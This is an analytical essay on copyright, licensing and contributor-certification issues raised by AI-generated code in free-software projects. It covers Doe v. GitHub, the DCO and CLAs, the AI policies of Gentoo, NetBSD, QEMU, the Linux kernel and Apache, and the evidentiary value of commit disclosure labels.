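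Intent does matter to whether a company is liable for what its users do. According to GitHub's *Developer policy update*, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* (2026) protects service providers from automatic liability for their users' infringement when there is no evidence that the providers meant to encourage or contribute to it. A site that only hosts the router company's code could rely on this ruling, but the router company could not.

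Free-software projects face the same risk when they accept AI-generated code, and some ban it partly for this reason. If a contribution to the firewall reproduces code from another project under version 2 of the GPL, the volunteers can usually fix this by restoring the missing notices. If it reproduces code from a closed program, they have to remove it or get permission.

### Doe v. GitHub

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* sued over reproduced code in a different way. They had published code on GitHub under various open-source licences, most of which require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the copyright notice. GitHub, OpenAI and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had used the site's public code to train Copilot and Codex. The complaint alleged that these tools sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies of the programmers' code without those notices.

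The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and did not claim that the output infringed their copyrights, as EFF (2025) pointed out. Section 1202(b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms, and distributing copies of works while knowing that someone has removed this information without permission. In each case the defendant must at least have had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement. A section 1202 claim is harder to prove than ordinary infringement, but it has advantages for free-software developers. Most courts let people sue under section 1202 without registering their copyright, and a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

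The trial court dismissed the claim because the output was not identical to the programmers' code. In September 2024 it let the programmers appeal this point before the rest of the case was finished, according to *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024).

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) said the programmers had the right to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. But they had not described a violation of section 1202(b) because, by their own account, Copilot did not remove notices from a copy of their code but created "new works that never contained that information".

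CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the opinion as requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that show removal or alteration, not just that a similar or derivative work lacks the notice. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting GitHub, adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the notice. The ruling therefore seems to depend on what happened to the notice, not on whether the two pieces of code are identical.

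The Ninth Circuit's reading is closer to the text of section 1202, which prohibits removing or altering copyright management information, such as licence terms, but doesn't say that every copy must include it. This reading leaves a gap when a model reproduces a file and omits the notice. The opposing view is that the section exists to keep licence terms with a work. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a student note published six months before the ruling, describes the section as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy this information too. That would suit copyleft well, since people can't follow licence terms they never see.

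The phrase "new works" means only that Copilot did not start with a copy of the programmers' code and delete the notice. The output could still be unoriginal, and it could still infringe the copyright in the code it resembles. The programmers had not claimed infringement, so the court did not rule on it.

The ruling does not decide whether training on public code is fair use, so CCIA's headline that it "saves AI training" goes too far. The programmers also argued that the companies had removed notices when they prepared the training data. The court refused to consider this argument because it came too late, and Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers had not given the court enough notice of it. Another plaintiff could still raise it.

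Two breach-of-contract claims also remain in the trial court, and at least one is based on the open-source licences. If that claim succeeds, it could give developers a way to enforce licence terms against an AI company without proving infringement. They would have to show that the company agreed to those terms, and the company could argue that copyright law preempts the claim.

For now, free-software developers in the Ninth Circuit can't sue an AI company under section 1202 merely because its system produces similar code without their notices. They have a better case against someone who takes a GPL file and deletes the notice. A coding agent might do the same if it opens a GPL file, makes a few changes and saves the file without the notice. Unlike Copilot as the programmers described it, that agent would have started with a copy that contained the notice. The developers would still have to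 prove that the person or company responsible for the agent had the required knowledge and intent.

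## What projects require of contributors who use AI

Free-software projects depend on contributors to tell them where code came from. Long before coding agents existed, many projects asked contributors for a formal assurance that they had the right to submit a change. The projects wrote those assurances for code that people write and own. Since 2024, many have added rules about AI, ranging from outright bans to little more than a requirement that contributors understand what they submit.

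### How projects secure rights in contributions

The Linux kernel introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) in 2004. A year earlier the SCO Group had sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux, and the kernel's developers wanted a record of who vouched for each change. A contributor certifies the DCO by adding a "Signed-off-by" line, with a name and email address, to a commit. Contributors keep their copyright and license the code to everyone on the project's usual terms.

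A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract that a contributor normally signs once, before their first contribution. The Apache Software Foundation's version for individuals gives the foundation a permanent copyright licence, which it may pass on to others, and a patent licence. The contributor still owns the code, and because the copyright licence is non-exclusive, the foundation can't sue anyone for infringing the contributor's copyright.

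Some GNU projects, including the text editor Emacs, go further and ask contributors to assign their copyright to the Free Software Foundation. The foundation then owns the code and can register it and sue over it without finding dozens of contributors. In return, it promises to keep the code free and lets contributors go on using what they wrote. Emacs accepts small changes, up to about 15 lines, without an assignment. GNU's compiler collection, GCC, also required assignment until 2021, when it began accepting the DCO as an alternative.

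### Whether anyone can certify an agent's code

The DCO has four clauses. A contributor certifies that (a), (b) or (c) is true of the contribution, and agrees to (d).

Clause (a) covers a contribution that was "created in whole or in part by me" and that the contributor has the right to submit under the licence indicated in the file. A volunteer who writes a function by hand or thoroughly reworks an agent's draft can truthfully certify both points, but both are open to dispute for the firewall's charts module, which an agent wrote from a few short prompts.

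Clause (b) is for a contribution based on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", is under a suitable open-source licence. It fits a bug fix well, because a volunteer who has an agent repair the firewall starts with code already under the GPL. But the clause still describes the changes as created in whole or in part by the contributor. The clause is also hard to apply to a new module, because if the model drew on particular programs in its training data, the contributor doesn't know which ones or their licences.

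Clause (c) of the Developer Certificate of Origin covers code that "some other person" certified and passed on, and that the contributor has not changed. An AI agent isn't a person, so contributors can't rely on its certification. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* accordingly forbids agents to add sign-off lines and requires the human submitter to review the code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it.

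In clause (d) the contributor accepts that the contribution and the sign-off are public, and that the project may keep the record indefinitely. Using AI doesn't change these terms, which also cover anything the contributor writes in the record about using an agent.

On the reading that lets people certify an agent's code, the words "in part" don't set a minimum, so someone who wrote the instructions and corrected the result created part of the contribution. The DCO also doesn't require the contributor to own a copyright. Anyone has the right to submit public-domain code, since nobody can object to it. The kernel's history supports this. Employees of the National Security Agency have signed off on changes to SELinux, a security system the agency developed for Linux, although code that federal employees write as part of their duties has no US copyright.

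On the opposite reading, a person who typed a one-sentence prompt supplied an idea but created none of the code. The right to submit code "under" a licence implies the power to grant that licence, which nobody has over public-domain code. The contributor also can't be sure that the model didn't reproduce someone else's work. Clause (a) lacks the phrase "to the best of my knowledge", so a contributor whose agent copied someone else's function has certified something false, even if they believed it was true.

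The SELinux example answers only the objection that contributors can't license code they hold no copyright in. Those engineers had no copyright to license, but they did write their code. So the permissive reading seems correct about the right to submit, because the DCO exists to keep out code that somebody could object to. It is much weaker on whether the contributor created the code. A contributor who restructured the agent's module can truthfully sign, but one who only asked for it has to read "in part by me" very loosely.

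In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, posted ten patches to speed up the reading of files that many processors share. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes a report that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and that he ran the benchmarks himself. If his direction determined how the code was organised, he created part of it in the ordinary sense. If he mainly set a performance target and judged the results, clause (a) fits less well, even though few people understand that code better than he does.

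No clause in the current certificate accurately describes the charts module, so someone who wants to contribute it has to choose the least inaccurate one. Adding a clause that lets contributors say "an AI system wrote this, and I know of nobody who owns it" would avoid the problem.

### What the project receives if nobody owns the code

| Instrument | What the project normally gets | What it gets if an agent wrote everything |
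|---|---|---|
| DCO | An assurance about origin, alongside the contributor's licence | The assurance |
| Apache's CLA | A broad copyright licence, a patent licence and promises about origin | The promises, and perhaps the patent licence |
| Assignment to the Free Software Foundation | The copyright | No copyright |

Apache's agreement defines a contribution as an "original work of authorship", so an agent's module may fall outside the agreement altogether, much as it may fall outside GPL version 3's definition of a program. In that case, even the patent licence might not apply. Section 5 also has contributors represent that each contribution is their "original creation", although section 7 lets them submit other people's work separately if they label it and identify its source. Apache's unofficial draft describes these promises more loosely, as a statement that the code is the contributor's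 original work or that they have the right to submit it. That statement is easier to make honestly, but contributors still have to sign the agreement as written.

AI-generated code undermines copyright assignment the most, because assignment is meant to give one organisation clear ownership. Published versions of the foundation's contract have required contributors to warrant that they are the sole copyright holder. If that warranty were false, the foundation might have a claim against the volunteer, but it would have no copyright to enforce against the router company.

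Assignment does help with the human-written code that remains. If the firewall's volunteers had all assigned their copyright to one owner, that owner could still sue over every protected line that remained after twenty years of AI-written replacements.

### Bans at Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU

A project may restrict AI-generated code because the code might have no owner, because someone else might own it, or because people have to review it. These concerns lead to different rules, though reports often group them under "copyright" or "quality".

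Gentoo is a Linux distribution that licenses its instructions for building packages under version 2 of the GPL. In April 2024 its council banned contributions created with the help of AI language tools. The council warned that generated material could infringe other people's copyrights, weaken Gentoo's own copyright claims and undo the guarantees of copyleft, and that plausible but wrong output creates an unfair amount of work for reviewers. It also had ethical objections, including to AI companies' use of energy and water. The ban applies only to Gentoo's own work, so the distribution can still package programs whose developers use AI.

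In May 2024, NetBSD, an operating system under a permissive licence, changed its commit guidelines to presume that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning that the project may not have the right to distribute it. Developers need written approval from the core team before committing such code. The rule addresses the risk of infringement. A lack of copyright in the code would matter little to NetBSD, because its licence already lets companies put the code in closed products.

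QEMU, a program under version 2 of the GPL that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a policy in June 2025 of declining contributions believed to contain or derive from AI-generated content. It did so because its developers considered the copyright and licence status of AI output unsettled and could not see how contributors would comply with clauses (b) and (c) of the DCO. They worried mostly that output could include training material under incompatible licences, and did not base the ban on the work of reviewing. Contributors could still use AI for research, static analysis and debugging if none of its output went into the contribution. According to *A couple small clarifications* (bronson, 2025), a reader's comment on LWN, the maintainer of Git proposed guidelines with the same exception in 2025.

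In May 2026 daily.dev, a news service for programmers, still listed all three projects as banning AI contributions entirely, though NetBSD's rule has always allowed them with approval. It is less clear how typical these projects are. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, wrote that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, but gave no count. By contrast, daily.dev reported that several large projects, including Fedora, LLVM and Rocky Linux, were settling on disclosure.

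### The Linux kernel's rules

The kernel, which is under version 2 of the GPL only, reached its first project-wide policy in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*. It allowed AI-assisted contributions as long as a person signed off and an "Assisted-by" line identified the tool and the model's version. The documentation gave this example:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

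The last two words are the names of ordinary programs that analyse code.

The line did not last long. On 1 July, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model), arguing that naming models gave AI companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Around then, at least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting patches. On 2 July, another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement, writing that many people tried in good faith to follow it but not everyone did, and that it wasn't clear what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that a separate document still called for contributors to disclose their tools, and wanted the instructions to keep referring to it.

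The kernel first adopted Brauner's shorter line. Then, on 8 October, about 30 senior developers at the annual Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the next release, about 10%, carried the line. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that around 90% of contributors were using AI. His figure is a share of contributors and the 10% is a share of changes, so they aren't directly comparable, but nobody at the meeting seems to have thought the line captured most AI use. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Torvalds worried that a compulsory label would put people off the tools.

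On 16 October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) noted that the change was still a proposed patch. The Linux kernel documentation no longer includes the requirement, but it still includes the rules on sign-offs, human review and compatibility with the GPL.

The change to how contributors declare AI-generated code removed a label, but the summit still wanted them to explain how they had made a patch, preferably in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Slashdot's headline, that maintainers can now submit AI-generated code without declaring it, is therefore misleading. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should also disclose when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. They should identify the tools and the parts they affected, and include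 the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. For longer sessions, a summary is enough. Using a tool to complete a variable name doesn't require disclosure, but having a chatbot write a new function does, as does submitting a generated file that was cleaned up by hand.

These guidelines exist mainly to save reviewers' time. One reviewer gave up memory-management duties because "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). Individual maintainers may treat an AI-generated patch like any other, give it lower priority, demand extra tests or reject it outright. In the discussion of Layton's proposal, two developers said they used disclosure to decide how to review a patch. One of them wanted the information when the patch arrived but didn't need a permanent label.

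The kernel's rules deal with infringement by making the submitter responsible for licensing, but they don't mention the possibility that nobody owns the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that this is a serious mistake. According to LPAR, if nobody can tell which parts of Linux an AI system wrote, nobody can claim copyright in Linux in the United States, and companies will be able to make it proprietary.

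That goes too far. The Copyright Office guidance that LPAR quotes is about applications for registration, and copyright exists without registration. A kernel developer who sues has to prove ownership of only their own code, and much of the kernel was written before coding agents existed. LPAR has a better argument about new code, which is that a label in a commit stays with the change, while a cover letter usually survives only in the mailing list's archive. A developer trying to prove in 2040 who wrote a function in 2027 would have to find the right email and hope that its author was candid.

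### Apache and other projects that accept AI-generated code

The Apache Software Foundation, whose licence is permissive, has had guidance on AI tools since 2023. It allows generated code if the tool's terms don't conflict with open-source licensing and the contributor has reasonable grounds to think any third-party material in the output is used with permission. It recommends a "Generated-by" line in the commit.

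The unofficial Apache draft adds that contributors don't need to own the copyright in code to contribute it. This is sensible for a permissive project, which loses little when code has no owner.

The draft is too generous about what counts as authorship. It treats a work as fully protected when a person makes the creative decisions, and counts reviewing the output and accepting some suggestions as signs of control. The Copyright Office doesn't treat approval of an output as authorship, so a contributor who followed the draft might believe they owned a module they had only checked. Its advice to write down what the person edited and how they integrated it is more useful.

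Projects that want disclosure differ on where it should go. OpenInfra's *AI policy*, from the foundation behind the cloud software OpenStack, requires a machine-readable label in the commit's metadata whenever AI materially shaped the work, so that people can trace its origin. As a developer pointed out in the kernel's July debate, Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, requires disclosure but forbids such labels in commits. Both projects use the permissive Apache licence.

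The table compares the concerns behind each policy.

| Project | Licence | Rule on AI-generated code | Missing copyright | Infringement | Review burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | GPL version 2 | Ban, April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetBSD | Permissive | Ban without written approval, May 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| QEMU | GPL version 2 | Ban, June 2025 | Partly, as unsettled status | Yes | No |
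| Linux kernel | GPL version 2 only | Accepted, with a person responsible, April 2026; label dropped in October | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apache | Permissive | Accepted under conditions, 2023 | Discussed in the draft, but no obstacle | Yes | No |

Concern about infringement explains these projects' rules better than concern about losing copyleft. If they were mainly worried about copyleft, the GPL projects would have the strictest rules, but the permissively licensed NetBSD has a ban and the GPL-licensed Linux kernel doesn't. Infringement is a risk for every project, and in some ways a greater one for permissive projects. If a model reproduces GPL code, the kernel may only have to restore the notices, but NetBSD would have to remove the code or accept copyleft terms in a system it wants to keep permissive.

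Of these five projects, only Gentoo clearly treats the loss of copyleft as a reason to refuse code. The kernel probably has less reason to worry than most projects, because its parts are hard to use separately. A small GPL library that copied the kernel's policy would be taking a larger risk.

### What free-software organisations recommend

On 18 June 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy published its advice on generative AI, which a committee of its staff and outside volunteers had been working on since November 2025 (*LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, 2026). The committee had come to think that banning AI was no longer a good strategy on its own (*Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS*, 2026). The Conservancy still supports projects that choose a ban, but asks them to turn contributors away politely.

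*Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* ranks full disclosure fifth in importance among its 14 points and calls it a moral imperative. Under this point, contributors should at least name the AI system and its version and briefly describe how it helped, in a machine-readable form in the commit log. The kernel asked for the system and version until July, but has since moved toward asking for less detail.

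The seventh point is that contributors should save their prompts and notes and archive them as if they were part of the program's source code. This would preserve the best available evidence of what a person contributed, including evidence that the person contributed only a sentence.

The Software Freedom Conservancy warns against concluding too quickly that AI systems remove copyright from code and ruin copyleft. It recommends releasing AI-assisted work under a copyleft licence while the courts work out the law, since nothing prevents a developer from doing so. This is reasonable for work that combines human and AI contributions, where the licence covers whatever a person turns out to own. For a program that an AI agent wrote alone, the licence may have no legal effect.

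The Conservancy also says that someone who asks an AI system to patch a copyleft program must license the changes under the program's licence. That is right if they distribute the patched program as a whole, but this requirement doesn't give them a copyright in the lines the system added.

In August 2026 FSFE endorsed the Conservancy's advice on disclosure as a basis for working out which code is copyrighted and which can be licensed. It also recommended that developers document their own work, which matters more for ownership than disclosure does. This documentation should include the code they wrote, how they selected and arranged the components, and how much they changed the AI's output.

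In autumn 2025, Krzysztof Siewicz, who runs licensing work at the US Free Software Foundation, told GNU developers that the foundation was still surveying projects and had no guidance yet on AI-assisted contributions. He regarded copyright in AI output as an open question but thought that enough human work on the output could make it copyrightable. The foundation was not then planning a new version of the GPL in response. Its FAQ already accepts public-domain code in GPL programs.

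### What a commit record can prove

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops tools for kernel contributors, suggested a more informative label in July. Ryabitsev (2026) gave an example from his own project, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which shows what the system did without advertising a product. The following record is an invented example for the firewall that combines those labels with the kernel's original format and FSFE's advice to describe the human work:

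```
settings: split the parser and rewrite its error handling

An agent drafted this parser from a two-page specification. The contributor then split the main function into three, replaced all error handling, and removed the agent's cache by hand.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus [codegen, tests]
Signed-off-by: Maria Lopez <email address>
```

If the router company copies this parser and Lopez sues, the record shows what work she claimed to have done and when, long before she had a stake in a lawsuit. Her lawyer can use it to decide which parts to rely on, and it helps her complete an accurate disclaimer when she registers the code. It doesn't prove that her three functions are original enough for copyright, or that the company copied them rather than the agent's part.

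The last two lines would be much less useful without the description above them. "Assisted-by" could mean that the system wrote one test or the whole parser. Almost all these labels record what the machine did rather than the human contribution on which copyright depends. Even the signature is only an assurance about the code's origin, and as Apache's draft accepts, a person can have the right to submit code they don't own.

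The record is also easier to use against Lopez than for her. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a person generally can't offer their own out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, but the other side can offer it against them. The company could therefore easily quote "an agent drafted this parser", while Lopez would normally have to testify about her changes herself or show that the log qualifies for an exception, such as the one for routine business records. Since December 2024 the rules have made clear that such statements can also be used against someone whose claim derives from the person who made them. If Lopez had assigned her copyright to the Free Software Foundation, the company could use her words against the foundation too.

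She could get stronger evidence by committing the agent's draft unchanged, then committing her edits separately, so that anyone could see exactly what she had added. But the project would then be publishing the unowned draft without her edits, and the company could copy that draft without copying any of her work.

A maintainer who registers copyright in the firewall without disclaiming the generated code will struggle to call the omission an honest mistake if the project's log labels that code as AI-generated.

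How a commit credits an AI tool may matter a little. Coding agents often add a line to commit messages naming themselves as co-author, and a defendant could argue that the project thereby credited a machine with the writing. The daily.dev summary prefers "Assisted-by" because it keeps the person as author. A judge would still look at who determined the expression, so changing the label won't secure copyright in a module that no person reworked.

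A missing label is very weak evidence that a person wrote the code. By the kernel's figures, 16,649 of the changes in one release had no "Assisted-by" line, and a court could hardly infer that people wrote all of them. A defendant could even use the summit's discussion to argue that the absence of a label means nothing. A project whose contributors consistently follow a disclosure rule would be in a better position, but it would need some evidence that they do.

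### Why bans are hard to enforce

If a maintainer asks whether a patch came from an agent, the contributor can deny it. One developer wrote in the July debate on the kernel's label that this had probably already happened in the memory-management code, where a submission could show many signs of AI without definite proof. A disclosure rule also relies on contributors to be honest. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 labelled commits in an early version of the previous release, about 5% of the total, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

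The people who cause the most work are also the least likely to follow a project's AI rules. In January, when other developers wanted the documentation to address low-quality AI patches, Torvalds replied that people who send such patches don't label them. A ban therefore mainly affects careful contributors, who either stop using the tools, stop contributing or lie about using AI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that also publishes software, finds AI-generated code exhausting to review but decided against banning it from its own projects. EFF considered a ban impractical because the tools are so widespread. A ban is also difficult to define now that editors suggest completions as people type. QEMU's ban exempts research and debugging, so a contributor may read an agent's solution and then write a similar one by hand, and the finished patch won't show how much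 they took from it.

Bans still have some effect. They let a maintainer close a patch that an agent obviously wrote without a long review, and they probably keep out a good deal of generated code from people who follow rules. They also give a GPL project some protection in court. If a contributor to Gentoo hid that an agent had written their code, and Gentoo later registered the code without a disclaimer, the ban would support Gentoo's claim that it made an honest mistake. But that would only save the registration for the parts that people wrote. The hidden code would still have no owner, and the project would have no record of which lines were generated.
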